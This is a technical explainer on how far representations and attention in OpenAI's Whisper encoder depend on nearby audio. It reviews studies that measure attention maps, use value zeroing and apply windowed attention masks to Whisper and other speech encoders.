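# Temporal locality of representations and attention in the Whisper encoder

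## The Whisper encoder and three meanings of temporal locality

Whisper is a family of speech recognition models that OpenAI released in 2022. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet, including 117,000 hours in languages other than English (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Each model has an encoder that turns 30 seconds of sound into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder that writes a transcript from those vectors one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers also use the encoder without the decoder. For example, Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes spoken and written instructions, joins the Whisper large-v3 encoder to a separate language model.

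Temporal locality means that the vector for a given moment mostly reflects the sound at that moment, so the vector for second 12 mostly reflects the audio from about second 12. The design doesn't guarantee this, because every vector can draw on the whole clip. Whether it does depends on what the model learned in training.

### From waveform to encoder frames

Whisper takes audio at 16,000 samples per second, so a 30-second clip has 480,000 samples. The software pads shorter recordings with silence. It then computes a log-mel spectrogram, which shows the sound's energy at each pitch and time. Mintlify's *log mel spectrogram*, a documentation page for the Whisper code, gives the constants. A window of 400 samples (25 ms) moves along the waveform in steps of 160 samples (10 ms). At each step, the code measures the energy at every frequency, sums it into 80 bands (128 in large-v3) and takes the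 logarithm. This produces one column of the spectrogram, called a mel frame, and each clip has 3,000 of them. The final scaling step depends on the loudest value anywhere in the clip, so even the mel frames are not perfectly local in time.

Two convolutions of width three come next, each computing every output from three neighbouring inputs. The first keeps the length at 3,000, and the second moves two steps at a time, which leaves 1,500 vectors. These vectors are the encoder frames. They are 20 ms apart, which is also the resolution of the timestamps Whisper can write into a transcript.

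Each second of audio corresponds to 50 encoder frames, so frame *i* lies at about *i* × 0.02 seconds. A word spoken between 3.0 and 3.5 seconds occupies roughly frames 150 to 175. In a set of French recordings studied in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023), the average word lasted 369 ms and covered 19 frames.

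The spacing of 20 ms is not the amount of sound behind a frame. Cho, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Stride-k Subsampling*, who tested how many frames Whisper can do without, worked out the larger figure. An encoder frame takes in three neighbouring outputs of the first convolution, and each of those takes in three mel frames. The threes overlap, so together they cover five mel frames and not nine. With a window of *W* = 25 ms, a step of *H* = 10 ms and *r* = 5 mel frames, the span is

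*R* = *W* + (*r* − 1) × *H* = 25 + 4 × 10 = 65 ms.

Before any attention acts, each frame covers 65 ms of audio, the shortest stretch it represents. Two frames *k* positions apart share 65 − 20*k* ms of audio, or none if that number is negative. Adjacent frames therefore share 45 ms, more than two thirds of what each covers. The overlap falls to 25 ms at a distance of two, 5 ms at three, and zero at four.

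A click lasting one millisecond falls within the span of three or four encoder frames, so even an ideal click detector might stay active for 60 or 80 ms. The 65 ms window fades towards its edges, so sound there has little effect. In wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, which learn from audio without transcripts, frames also come every 20 ms, but each initially covers only 25 ms, so neighbours share just 5 ms. Results about time in those models therefore do not carry over to Whisper frame for frame.

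### Attention, neurons and features

Before the main layers, the code adds a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each frame, different for every position. Attention by itself does not account for the order of frames. The pattern adds this information, so a model can learn to favour nearby frames.

The frames then pass through a stack of identical layers, whose number depends on model size. The layer, head and parameter counts below come from Radford and colleagues. The neuron counts follow from the code, which gives each layer four times as many neurons as the frame vector has dimensions.

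| | Whisper tiny | Whisper large |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder layers | 4 | 32 |
| Attention heads per layer | 6 | 20 |
| Attention heads in the whole encoder | 24 | 640 |
| Numbers in each frame vector | 384 | 1,280 |
| Neurons per layer | 1,536 | 5,120 |
| Parameters, encoder and decoder together | 39 million | 1,550 million |

Each layer has two parts, self-attention and a small feed-forward network called an MLP. Each part computes something from the frame vector and adds the result to that vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

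Self-attention is the step in which frames exchange information. Each head computes three shorter vectors from every frame: a query, a key and a value. To update frame *i*, the head compares the query of *i* with the key of every frame *j* and turns the scores into weights:

α(*i*, *j*) = softmax over *j* of ( *q*(*i*) · *k*(*j*) / √*d* ),

where *d* is the length of the query, 64 in every size of Whisper. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. The head then sums the value vectors of all frames in proportion to their weights, and the layer adds this mixture, after one more linear step, to frame *i*. Whisper's encoder has no mask, so *j* runs over all 1,500 positions, silent padding included. The receptive field of every frame, meaning all the input that could reach it, is the full clip from the first layer onward.

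The MLP works on one frame at a time. It expands the vector to four times its length, applies a function called GELU that mostly suppresses negative values, and shrinks the result back. A neuron is one of the numbers in the expanded vector. People look for meaning in neurons first because, as Sadov explains in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, GELU acts on each number separately, which makes a concept somewhat more likely to line up with a single number. The residual stream has no such bias, because one could rotate all its axes, adjust the weights to match, and get the same transcripts.

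To find meaningful directions in the residual stream, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second, much smaller network. It turns a vector *x* into a long list *f*(*x*) = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁), where σ sets most entries to zero, and rebuilds the vector as *W*₂*f*(*x*) + *b*₂. Training pushes the rebuilt vector towards the original. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) does this for every encoder layer of Whisper small, turning vectors of 768 numbers into lists of 6,144 entries, with about 50 active per frame. Each entry is a sparse autoencoder feature. "Feature" on its own means any such entry, or any neuron, whose activity tracks some property of the sound.

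A neuron or feature at frame *i* is a function of the vector at frame *i* alone, so it has no time window of its own. If its value depends on a word spoken two seconds earlier, attention in the same layer or an earlier one has carried that information into frame *i*.

After the last encoder layer, the decoder generates the transcript. Like the encoder, it has self-attention, which covers the tokens generated so far. It also has cross-attention, in which the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the encoder's 1,500 output frames. Context can therefore enter a transcript through attention among frames in the encoder or, later, through attention among text tokens in the decoder.

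### Three claims under one name

Ellena Reid first made the claim of temporal locality for Whisper in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023), a study of Whisper tiny from a summer research programme in AI safety. Reid mapped the encoder's attention and found it "highly localized", unlike attention in text models, which often picks out words by meaning rather than distance. When Reid narrowed the attention window, the transcript of an example clip stayed fairly accurate, and Reid concluded that the encoder stores audio in a localized way. Reid also labelled neurons by playing the audio around the moment when each was most active.

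The three meanings of temporal locality concern where attention weights fall, what a frame depends on, and when a feature is active.

A head has **attention locality** if most of its weight α(*i*, *j*) for frame *i* goes to frames *j* close to *i*. One can check this by summing the weights within, say, 25 frames on either side. The sum does not account for the value vectors, and a large weight on a value vector near zero moves almost no information. Mohebbi and colleagues compared raw weights in speech models with measures that do account for the value vectors. One of these measures sets the value vectors of a chosen word to zero and records how much the other frames change. The raw weights were nearly uniform where the other measures identified the words that mattered, and the researchers advise against relying on raw weights.

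**Effective context** is the stretch of input audio where a change noticeably alters a given encoder frame. The term comes from *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (Meng, Goldwater and Tang, 2025), which distinguishes the context a model can access from the context it uses. Meng et al. test this by altering part of the input. If the output hardly changes, the model was not using that part. They applied the test to HuBERT and similar models and left Whisper for future work. The length of the effective context depends on how much change counts as noticeable.

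A short effective context can still be longer than a single speech sound. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) shows that in wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, properties of the previous and next phones can be recovered from the middle frame of a phone (one spoken sound, such as [m]). For example, the frame contains information about whether the previous sound was voiced. It contains hardly any information about phones two positions away. The models store information about the previous, current and next phones in nearly perpendicular directions, which keeps it separate. Whisper has a different front end and different training, so the result is only suggestive for Whisper, but it is a reason not to treat a frame inside an [m] as a record of [m] alone.

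**Activation span** is how long a neuron or feature stays active around its peak. Measuring it requires only a plot of activity against time and a threshold for "active". The plot does not show what caused the activity.

None of the three kinds of locality implies another. Suppose that every head in Whisper tiny reaches at most 25 frames (half a second) to either side, and that a speaker says "cooked" at 2 seconds (frame 100) and a consonant somewhere between "l" and "r" at 4 seconds (frame 200). Information about "cooked" can reach frame 125 in the first layer, 150 in the second, 175 in the third and 200 in the fourth. Suppose also that a feature for "r" in the fourth layer's output is active for three frames around frame 200, with a value of 0.9. If replacing "cooked" with "combed" lowers that value to 0.4 while the consonant stays the same, the feature's effective context reaches back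 two seconds, even though attention is local in every layer and the feature is active for only 60 ms.

A feature that detects a refrigerator hum from the 65 ms of audio behind each frame would give the opposite result. Its attention is local and its effective context is as short as possible, but if the hum lasts ten seconds, the feature is active for 500 frames in a row. For the remaining case, suppose a click feature is in a layer where the heads put half their weight on frames ten seconds away, but the value vectors there are close to zero. Replacing the distant audio then does not change the feature.

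| Made-up case | Attention weights local | Depends only on nearby audio | Active only briefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "r" feature that shifts with a word two seconds earlier | yes | no | yes |
| Hum feature computed from 65 ms of sound | yes | yes | no |
| Click feature with weight on distant, near-empty values | no | yes | yes |

### Reading features and explaining errors

Reid studied Whisper because models increasingly take in sound and images as well as text, and researchers who cannot interpret those inputs will struggle to interpret what a model does with them. Reid labeled 40 of the first 50 neurons in the third of Whisper tiny's four layers with a sound: "m" for one, "sh" or "ch" for another, noise or a microphone switching on for a few. Sadov later checked these neurons against recordings and found that the strongest activations matched Reid's labels.

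Such a label describes the sound at the peak, which may be nearly all the neuron responds to if its effective context is short. But if the context is long, a neuron labelled "m" could respond to "m" only in a certain kind of sentence, and nobody listening to the peak would notice. Reid's examples came from 10,000 two-second clips, so they could not have revealed a dependence on speech more than two seconds away.

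The same uncertainty applies to transcription errors. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) generated 700 sentences in which an unexpected word sounds like a more plausible one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper large-v3 wrote the plausible word in 153 of them (22%). In such an error, the sound may have been unclear at that moment, the rest of the sentence may have shifted the encoder frames towards "rice", or the decoder may have predicted "rice" from the words it had already written. A short effective context would rule out distant speech as an influence on the encoder's output. Local attention weights would not rule it out, and neither would a feature that responds briefly to "r" at the right time. Glazer and colleagues conclude that in their cases context has its effect inside the encoder and can override the sound.

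The French words *livre* and *livres* sound the same, so a model needs an earlier word such as *le* or *les* to choose the right spelling. In 1,000 recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly, Mohebbi and colleagues found that the encoder of Whisper medium made little use of that earlier word. The word contributed no more than it did in an untrained copy of the model, apart from a slight rise in layers 19 to 21 and 23 to 24. The decoder took the information from its own text instead. When the researchers silenced the earlier word in the audio but left it in the decoder's text, Whisper's confidence in the right spelling barely changed.

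The two results need not conflict. They come from models of different sizes, and a silent plural ending gives the encoder less acoustic information than a consonant it can misidentify. Neither result establishes how far back the encoder's context reaches, and in French the word that determines the ending usually comes right before the noun or verb, a fraction of a second away.

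## How far encoder attention reaches in each layer and head

Reid's claim that Whisper's attention is local began with a picture of attention weights. For every frame *i*, a head computes a row of 1,500 weights α(*i*, *j*), one for each frame *j*. The rows form a square table called an attention map. The weight that a frame gives itself is on the main diagonal, so a head that attends to nearby frames produces a narrow diagonal band. If many frames attend to the same moment, the map has a vertical stripe instead.

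### Measuring reach

Suppose a clip has five frames, and the scaled query-key scores in the second frame's row are 0.7, 2.5, 1.4, 0 and 0. The softmax first raises *e* to each score, which gives about 2, 12, 4, 1 and 1. It then divides each of these by their sum, 20, to give weights of 0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05.

The mean attention distance is the sum of each weight times the number of frames between *i* and *j*. Here it is 0.10 × 1 + 0.60 × 0 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.55 frames, or 11 ms at Whisper's spacing of 20 ms per frame.

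Entropy measures how widely the weights spread, wherever they fall:

*H*(*i*) = − Σ α(*i*, *j*) ln α(*i*, *j*), summed over *j*.

Entropy is zero if one frame gets all the weight and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of frames, if all frames get the same weight. The example row has an entropy of 1.16, out of a maximum of ln 5 = 1.61. *Listening with Attention* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) divides entropy by its maximum and uses the result to pick out focused heads in the decoder's cross-attention in Whisper large-v3. For an encoder row of 1,500 frames, the maximum is 7.31. The logarithm compresses the scale, so a head that spread its weight evenly over the 51 frames within half a second of the current one would score 3.93, more than half the maximum.

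For a measure that takes distance into account and runs from zero to one, Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, divide a row's mean distance by the largest distance possible from that position, and subtract the result from one:

*C*(*i*) = 1 − Σ α(*i*, *j*) |*i* − *j*| / max |*i* − *j*|.

This is the centrality of the row, *C*. From the second of five frames, the farthest frame is three steps away, so *C* = 1 − 0.55 / 3 = 0.82. The diagonality of a map is the average centrality of its rows.

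| Weights in the second frame's row | Mean distance (frames) | Entropy | Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.60 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 0.23 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.61 | 0.53 |

The first two rows contain the same five weights in a different order, so they have the same entropy, even though the second row puts most of its weight as far away as possible. A head can therefore have low entropy without being local.

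Equal attention weights give a diagonality of about 0.56 over a long clip, not zero. The score also depends on clip length because it measures distance relative to the farthest frame. In Whisper that frame is between 750 and 1,499 frames away, so even a high centrality of 0.90 corresponds to a mean distance of 1.5 to 3 seconds.

Mean distance is easier to read, but it doesn't show whether a head splits its attention between near and distant frames. A head with 95% of its weight on the current frame and 5% ten seconds away has a mean distance of half a second, as does a head that spreads its weight evenly over one second on either side.

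### Reid's map of Whisper tiny

*Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* presents a single map that combines all heads and layers of Whisper tiny, so it doesn't give the reach of each head or layer. The method for combining them comes from *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021), which developed it mainly for models that process images and text.

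The calculation keeps a running table *R*, whose entry for *i* and *j* estimates how relevant frame *j* is to frame *i*. Before the first layer no frame has received anything from another, so *R* starts with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In each layer the method takes the attention map *A* of every head and computes the gradient ∂*y*/∂*A*(*i*, *j*), which is how much an output score *y* would change if that one weight rose slightly. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. The resulting table, *Ā*, updates the running one:

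*R* ← *R* + *Ā* · *R*.

The first *R* on the right stands for the residual stream. The matrix product accounts for what earlier layers have already mixed in. Reid's rough version of the method does not remove negative products.

In an example with three frames and two identical layers, *Ā* is 0.3 for each frame on itself, 0.2 for each frame on the one before it, and zero elsewhere. After both layers, the row for the third frame is 0.04 for the first frame, 0.52 for the second and 1.69 for itself. The third frame has no direct weight on the first, so the 0.04 comes from two steps through the second frame (0.2 × 0.2). The map therefore includes indirect influence, but each step shrinks it. *R* also starts with ones on its diagonal, so the map has a diagonal before any attention is added.

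Raw attention weights can be large on frames that add almost nothing to a head's output, and the gradients correct for this. The output for frame *i* is the sum of α(*i*, *j*) *v*(*j*), so the gradient for one weight equals *g*(*i*) · *v*(*j*), where *g*(*i*) is the gradient of *y* with respect to that output. If the value vector *v*(*j*) is close to zero, so is the gradient, and the weight drops out of the map. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) makes the same point about gradient methods in general. But the gradients also make the map depend on the choice of *y*. Chefer and colleagues use the score of one class, such as an object in an image. A transcript has a score for every token, each of which could give a different map, and Reid does not state which one the map uses.

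Reid's attention map shows a narrow diagonal up to about frame 500, ten seconds into the clip, where the speech ends. All later frames, which make up the remaining two thirds of the map, attend back to the end of the speech, so their attention is not local. If each of those thousand frames attended only to frame 500, their mean attention distance would be ten seconds. An average over the whole clip would hide the narrow band during speech, so any figure for Whisper's attention distance needs to come with the range of frames it covers.

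### Differences between heads and layers

The map averages over heads, so it can't show whether they all behave alike. In a comment on Reid's post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggested computing how far away each head attends, and predicted that most encoder heads would be highly local but not all, "just like language models". Reid agreed after looking at the patterns head by head. About four of the six heads in each layer are highly local, and Reid could restrict them to ten frames (200 ms) on either side. One or two heads per layer reach further, and Reid wrote in reply to another reader that these do all the mixing of information between positions.

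Four local heads per layer would make 16 of the encoder's 24 heads local. The remarks include no table or threshold for "local", and "all" must be too strong, since a head with a 200 ms reach also mixes neighbouring frames. The long-range heads clearly matter, because restricting every head to ten frames, not only the local ones, produced an empty transcript for Reid's example clip. Nanda's comparison also weakens Reid's contrast between Whisper and text models. If most heads in a language model are local too, the models differ in what the remaining heads do.

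A later exploratory analysis of Whisper tiny plotted attention in the first head of each layer for one example. The attention diagonal is thin and sharp in the first layer, slightly broader in the second, and more diffuse in the third. In the fourth layer, attention instead concentrates on the early part of the sequence, with some vertical stripes. The same analysis plotted the entropy of all 24 heads in order, from the first layer to the last. Entropy rises slightly with depth, but much less than it varies between individual heads. One of the highest peaks is near position 15, in the third layer, and one of the lowest points is near position 5, in the first.

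The analysis concludes that attention is extremely local except in the last layer, but one recording and four heads are weak evidence for that. If one or two heads per layer reach far, as Reid reports, the first head of the fourth layer may be one of them, with four local heads beside it. A language model drafted the descriptions of the maps, and the analyst then checked them by eye. When a recording is padded with silence to 30 seconds, the speech is in the early part of the sequence, so a head that attended to speech and ignored padding would have produced much the same map.

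### What produces the diagonal

Two properties of the input favour nearby frames. Neighbouring frames share audio, so their vectors start out similar. The position pattern that the code adds before the first layer also makes them similar. It consists of a sine and a cosine at each of many frequencies ω, and sin *a* sin *b* + cos *a* cos *b* = cos(*a* − *b*). The dot product of the patterns for frames *i* and *j* is therefore

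Σ cos( ω (*i* − *j*) ), summed over the frequencies.

The dot product of two frames' sinusoidal position embeddings depends only on the distance between the frames and is largest at zero. With the 192 frequencies in Whisper tiny, it is 97% of its maximum at one frame, about 59% at 25 frames and 34% at 250. This peak is too broad to produce a thin diagonal in the attention map on its own, so the learned queries and keys have to sharpen it.

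Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking Clearly*, suspected that the position pattern was interfering with SimWhisper-Codec, a system they were building to compress and reconstruct speech. They argued that a vowel should have the same representation wherever it occurs, and that the pattern makes two instances differ. To test the pattern's role, they removed it from a trained encoder without changing the other weights, then plotted a middle layer's attention for the utterance "one, two, three, four, four, three, two, one".

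Removing the pattern reduced the attention map's diagonal dominance from 0.031 to 0.005. Attention spread across the sequence, with visible interactions around the repeated words. If diagonal dominance is the average attention weight from a frame to itself, equal weights over 1,500 frames would give 0.0007, so some attention remains concentrated on the diagonal even without the pattern. The audio shared between neighbouring frames could explain this.

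This result comes from one utterance and one layer, with the heads averaged together, but it is still the most direct evidence on why Whisper's attention is local. The trained model relies on position information to keep attention close, and when that information is removed, distant frames with similar sounds attend to each other. The result doesn't show how a Whisper model trained without position information from the start would behave.

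The same experiments also suggest that more local attention doesn't mean more local content. For each version of the encoder, the researchers trained a separate network to rebuild the sound from the last layer's frames. Sound rebuilt from the standard encoder scored 1.24 on PESQ, a measure of perceived speech quality on which the original recordings score 4.55. The version without the position pattern scored 2.95, so its frames retained more of the sound even though its attention was less local. In another test, on Mandarin recordings, the correlation between the true pitch and the pitch predicted from each frame of the standard encoder fell from 0.78 to 0.58 after the sixth layer. In a version with neither the position pattern nor the GELU steps in the opening convolutions, it stayed at about 0.76 throughout.

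### Local attention in other speech encoders

Diagonal attention maps also appear in speech models with quite different training, though not always in the same layers. Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues trained a recognition model with 12 encoder layers on 81 hours of people reading from the Wall Street Journal. Average diagonality was 0.575 in the lowest layer, barely above the value for equal weights, and 0.925 in the highest. Between those layers, heads in the same layer could differ sharply. The four heads in the sixth layer scored 0.99, 0.98, 0.69 and 0.63, a split similar to the one Reid describes in Whisper tiny.

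The researchers then trained models with no attention in the top layers, so those layers processed each frame independently. Replacing two layers raised the character error rate from 3.5% to 3.6%, and replacing six raised it to 4.2%. They explain both results by suggesting that once the lower layers have gathered enough context, the upper layers don't need to gather more.

In *On the Locality of Attention in Direct Speech Translation*, Alastruey, Ferrando and colleagues (2022) found almost the same degree of diagonality in speech translation as in transcription, although translation might seem to need more distant context because the model has to deal with meaning as well as sound. For each pair of frames, they measured the length of the vector that frame *j* adds to frame *i* in the attention step, value vector included, rather than using the raw attention weight. For a frame's contribution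 to itself, they also counted the vector that the residual connection carries over. About 65% of the total contribution fell on the main diagonal in each layer. This figure is high partly because it includes the residual connection, so it doesn't mean that frames give themselves 65% of their attention.

For each of the 12 layers, Alastruey and colleagues widened a window until the contributions beyond it were, on average, below a threshold. For English to German, the window was five frames in total for the fifth layer and 21 for the twelfth. The third layer got the smallest window, three frames, although 30% of its contribution lay outside. Its long-range contributions were spread too thinly for any single distance to pass the threshold. The researchers therefore kept full attention in the first three layers, restricted the other nine to their windows, and retrained the model. The translation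 score (BLEU, where higher is better) was 22.49, against 22.53 with full attention in every layer.

Streaming recognition, which transcribes speech as it arrives, is a more extreme case. *Do We Really Need Self-Attention for Streaming Automatic Speech Recognition?* (Dkhissi, Vielzeuf and colleagues, 2026) studied a Conformer, an encoder whose layers contain both attention and convolution. The model received speech in chunks of 1.28 seconds, or 32 frames, and had no access to anything outside the current chunk. In all 12 layers, the average attention map was a narrow band around the diagonal. Keeping only the seven central diagonals of each map raised the word error rate on clear recordings from 3.36% to 3.84%, and keeping only five raised it to 4.17%.

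Whisper has no such chunks, and its layers contain no convolution. In the Conformer, a convolution 31 frames wide can carry information across nearly the whole chunk, so attention is hardly needed for this. Dkhissi and colleagues also trained a version without any attention, and it reached 3.62%, which is better than the original model with seven diagonals, even though that model kept some attention. Part of the damage from masking a finished model evidently comes from the mismatch with its training rather than from losing information the task requires.

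The layers with the widest attention differ between these encoders. They are the lowest layers in the Wall Street Journal model and the first three in the translation model, where attention is narrow in the next few layers and somewhat wider again near the top. Attention in the four heads plotted for Whisper tiny gets wider in higher layers. Local attention seems common in speech encoders, but one can't infer the reach of a Whisper layer from a layer at the same depth in another model.

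### From attention weights to influence

How much a distant sound influences a frame depends partly on the length of its value vector, so a narrow diagonal of attention weights doesn't settle how far that influence reaches. An attention weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* gives this example and finds that in the language model GPT-2, vectors with low attention can be much longer than those with high attention. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted value vector, and Alastruey and colleagues build on that idea.

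Mohebbi and colleagues used value zeroing, a test that sets a word's value vectors to zero and leaves everything else in place. *Quantifying Context-Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, 2025), a tutorial that applies the test to Whisper base, explains that deleting the word's frames would change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights. Zeroing only the values keeps the weights the same, so the test studies the attention pattern the model actually used. It measures the change in the layer's output, which also includes the effects of the MLP and the residual connection.

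Value zeroing covers one layer at a time, so if an earlier layer has already moved information from *les* into the frames of *livres*, the test counts it as belonging to *livres*. To partly fill this gap, Mohebbi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from a noun's or verb's frames whether the word was singular or plural. In these recordings, only another word could reveal this. Accuracy rose gradually through Whisper's encoder layers and jumped at layer 20 in Whisper medium, one of the layers where value zeroing had found a slight contribution from the earlier word. Some of the context therefore reaches the frames, although the decoder does most of the disambiguation.

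Because of the residual connection, attention weights can overstate or understate the influence of distant frames. A head that attends across the whole clip changes a frame little if the update from attention is small compared with the frame's existing vector. The connection also preserves what earlier layers have added, so a layer with a perfectly diagonal attention map still passes on any information its frames already hold from five seconds away. Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues rely on this when they explain that attention in their upper layers is diagonal because the frames are already full of context.

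A few long-range heads can have the same effect, but averaging attention maps over heads can hide them. Suppose one of Whisper tiny's six heads spreads its weight evenly over 100 distant frames. Each frame gets a weight of 0.01, which falls to 0.0017 in the averaged map and is nearly invisible beside a bright diagonal. The model concatenates the heads' 64-number outputs instead of averaging across heads, so the long-range head supplies a sixth of the 384 numbers that go into the next step, however local the other five are.

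Whole layers can also matter less to transcription than their attention patterns suggest. *Six Layers Less* (2026) found that many of the 32 encoder layers in Whisper large-v3-turbo could be removed one at a time with only a small change in word error rate. Removing six together, all from the first half or the middle of the encoder, caused minor losses.

Cho and colleagues compared frames of the encoder's output up to five positions apart, using a score that equals one when two sets of vectors have the same arrangement. In Whisper large, similarity fell by 14% at the first step, 11% at the second and 5% at the third, then by only 1.5% and 0.5% at the next two. Similarity before the encoder layers declined more evenly, in line with the shrinking overlap in audio. The researchers point out that purely local processing should have produced a steady decline at the output too, and they infer that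 the encoder spreads information over a wider neighbourhood. But five frames cover only 100 ms, and anything all frames share, such as the speaker's voice, would also flatten the curve.

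## What happens when attention is restricted to a window

An attention map shows where a head puts its weight, but not whether the model needs the weight that falls far away. Masking tests this by blocking distant frames and seeing how the transcript changes. In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid let every frame of Whisper tiny attend only to the *k* nearest frames on either side. This windowed mask adds a number *M*(*i*, *j*) to each query-key score before the softmax:

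*M*(*i*, *j*) = 0 if |*i* − *j*| ≤ *k*, and −∞ otherwise.

A score of −∞ gives a weight of zero. The weights must still add up to one, so the mask also increases the weights on the frames inside the window. With *k* = 1, the example row from the previous section (0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 for the second of five frames) becomes 0.11, 0.67, 0.22, 0 and 0.

### Reid's test on one clip

Reid's clip comes from *Hot Ones*, an interview show where guests eat spicy chicken wings. The table splits each transcript into its opening sentence and any words that follow. The count of changed words is the total number of substitutions, deletions and insertions relative to the 14-word transcript at *k* = 750. Word error rate (WER) is this count divided by the number of words in the reference transcript.

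| *k* | Window on each side | Opening sentence | Words changed | Further words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 15 s | "hot ones. The show where celebrities answer hot questions while feeding even hotter wings." | 0 | none |
| 100 | 2 s | as above, but ending "what feeding, eating hot wings" | 3 | "I am Shana Evans. I'm Join Today." |
| 75 | 1.5 s | "The show with celebrities and their hot questions, what feeding, eating hot wings." | 8 | "Hi, I'm Shannon, and I'm joined today." |
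| 50 | 1 s | "The show where celebrities enter hot questions, what leading, what leading, what are we." | 10 | none |
| 20 | 0.4 s | missing | 14 | "I'm joined today" |
| 10 | 0.2 s | missing | 14 | none |

Reid treats *k* = 750 as the original setting, but with that window the first frame can attend only as far as the middle of the clip. An unrestricted window needs *k* = 1,499. The difference hardly matters when all the speech in a recording lies within 15 seconds.

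At *k* = 100 the sentence is intact except near its end. At 75 the show's title disappears and "answer" turns into "and their". At 50 the second half breaks down into repetition, and at 20 the whole sentence is gone.

The post's heading calls these effects "minimal", which understates them. Three of the 14 words changed, or 21%, and at *k* = 75, which Reid cites as still reasonably accurate, the figure is 57%. A reader could still tell what the clip is about. In the comments on the post, Nanda and Reid attribute the errors at *k* = 75 to the encoder's few long-range heads.

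The added words complicate the count because they are probably real speech. Sean Evans hosts *Hot Ones*, and "Shana Evans" and "Shannon" both look like mishearings of his name. Variants of "I'm joined today", a natural way to introduce a guest, appear at three different window sizes. The timing also fits. When Reid overwrote the encoder frames for 3 to 3.5 seconds in another test on this clip, "hot questions" disappeared from the transcript, so the opening sentence should end after about five seconds. In Reid's attention map, speech ends at ten seconds. If the map comes from the same clip, the *k* = 750 transcript is missing several seconds of speech.

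In that case, the original transcript, made with full attention, left out the introduction, and the transcript at *k* = 100 would be more complete. The decoder might instead have produced a stock introduction from its training on internet audio, though a near match to the host's name makes that less likely. Listening to the clip would show which happened. The table measures how far each transcript departs from the original, which may itself be wrong.

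### How reach grows with depth

A window of 75 frames sounds like a limit of 1.5 seconds, but it applies to one layer at a time. As in the earlier example of "cooked", information can travel another *k* frames in every layer, so after *L* layers the maximum reach in each direction is

*L* × *k* frames.

*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) derives the same rule for language models whose windows extend only backward. The growth is a practical problem for live transcription. *Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR* (Jia, Tamm and Van hamme, 2026) describes an encoder that processes speech in chunks. If every layer attended one chunk ahead, the output would depend on one future chunk per layer. With 12 layers and 768 ms chunks, the encoder would have to wait for more than nine seconds of future audio.

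Whisper tiny has four layers, so with *k* = 75 a frame can draw on information up to six seconds away in each direction. In a ten-second recording, a frame in the middle can reach the whole recording, but a frame at the start can reach only 60% of it. On average, a frame with a reach of *r* seconds covers 1 − (1 − *r*/10)² of the recording.

| *k* | Reach in one layer | Reach after four layers | Average share of a 10-second recording within reach |
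|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 s | 8 s | 96% |
| 75 | 1.5 s | 6 s | 84% |
| 50 | 1 s | 4 s | 64% |
| 20 | 0.4 s | 1.6 s | 29% |
| 10 | 0.2 s | 0.8 s | 15% |

The same *k* is a much weaker restriction in a larger model. *ASR Personalization in Pathological Voice* (2026) lists 6 encoder layers for Whisper base, 12 for small and 24 for medium. With *k* = 75, the maximum reach would be 9 seconds in base, 18 in small and 36 in medium. In a 32-layer encoder such as Whisper large, it would be 48 seconds, so the first frame could receive information from the last frame of the clip. Limiting that encoder's reach to six seconds would require a window of about nine frames.

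These are maximum distances, and much of the information may be lost before it travels that far. If each frame kept nothing of its own vector and averaged its window evenly, typical reach would grow only with the square root of the number of layers, so four layers would double it instead of quadrupling it. The residual connection weakens distant influence further. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* concludes that the effective reach is around one window, however many layers there are.

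*LT2* (2026), a paper on language models, quantifies the argument. Information from *d* windows away needs about *d* steps to reach a frame. If a frame keeps a share α of its own vector in each layer and takes 1 − α from its window, the share of that distant information shrinks to roughly (1 − α)^*d*. With α = 0.95, it falls to 1% after 1.5 windows, or 2.3 seconds for *k* = 75.

The answer depends heavily on α. If α is 0.65, the share that Alastruey and colleagues found in their speech translation encoder, the distance is 4.4 windows, which is more than four layers can cover. The formula also assumes that heads spread their weight evenly, but a trained head can put most of it at the far edge of its window. The effective reach at *k* = 75 could therefore be between about two and six seconds.

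### What the transcripts can establish

The readable transcript at *k* = 75 suggests that Whisper tiny can transcribe the gist of this clip without carrying information further than six seconds. This is a weak form of locality, since the average frame could still draw on most of a ten-second recording. It does not show that a frame depends only on its own word or the words next to it, because even a single layer's window holds three or four words on either side at ordinary speaking speed.

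The transcript at *k* = 10 was empty, but this does not prove that transcription needs sound from more than 0.8 seconds away. Whisper was trained without a mask, and that mismatch may harm the output more than the missing information does. A good transcript would have been strong evidence for locality, because it would have shown that more distant sound was not needed.

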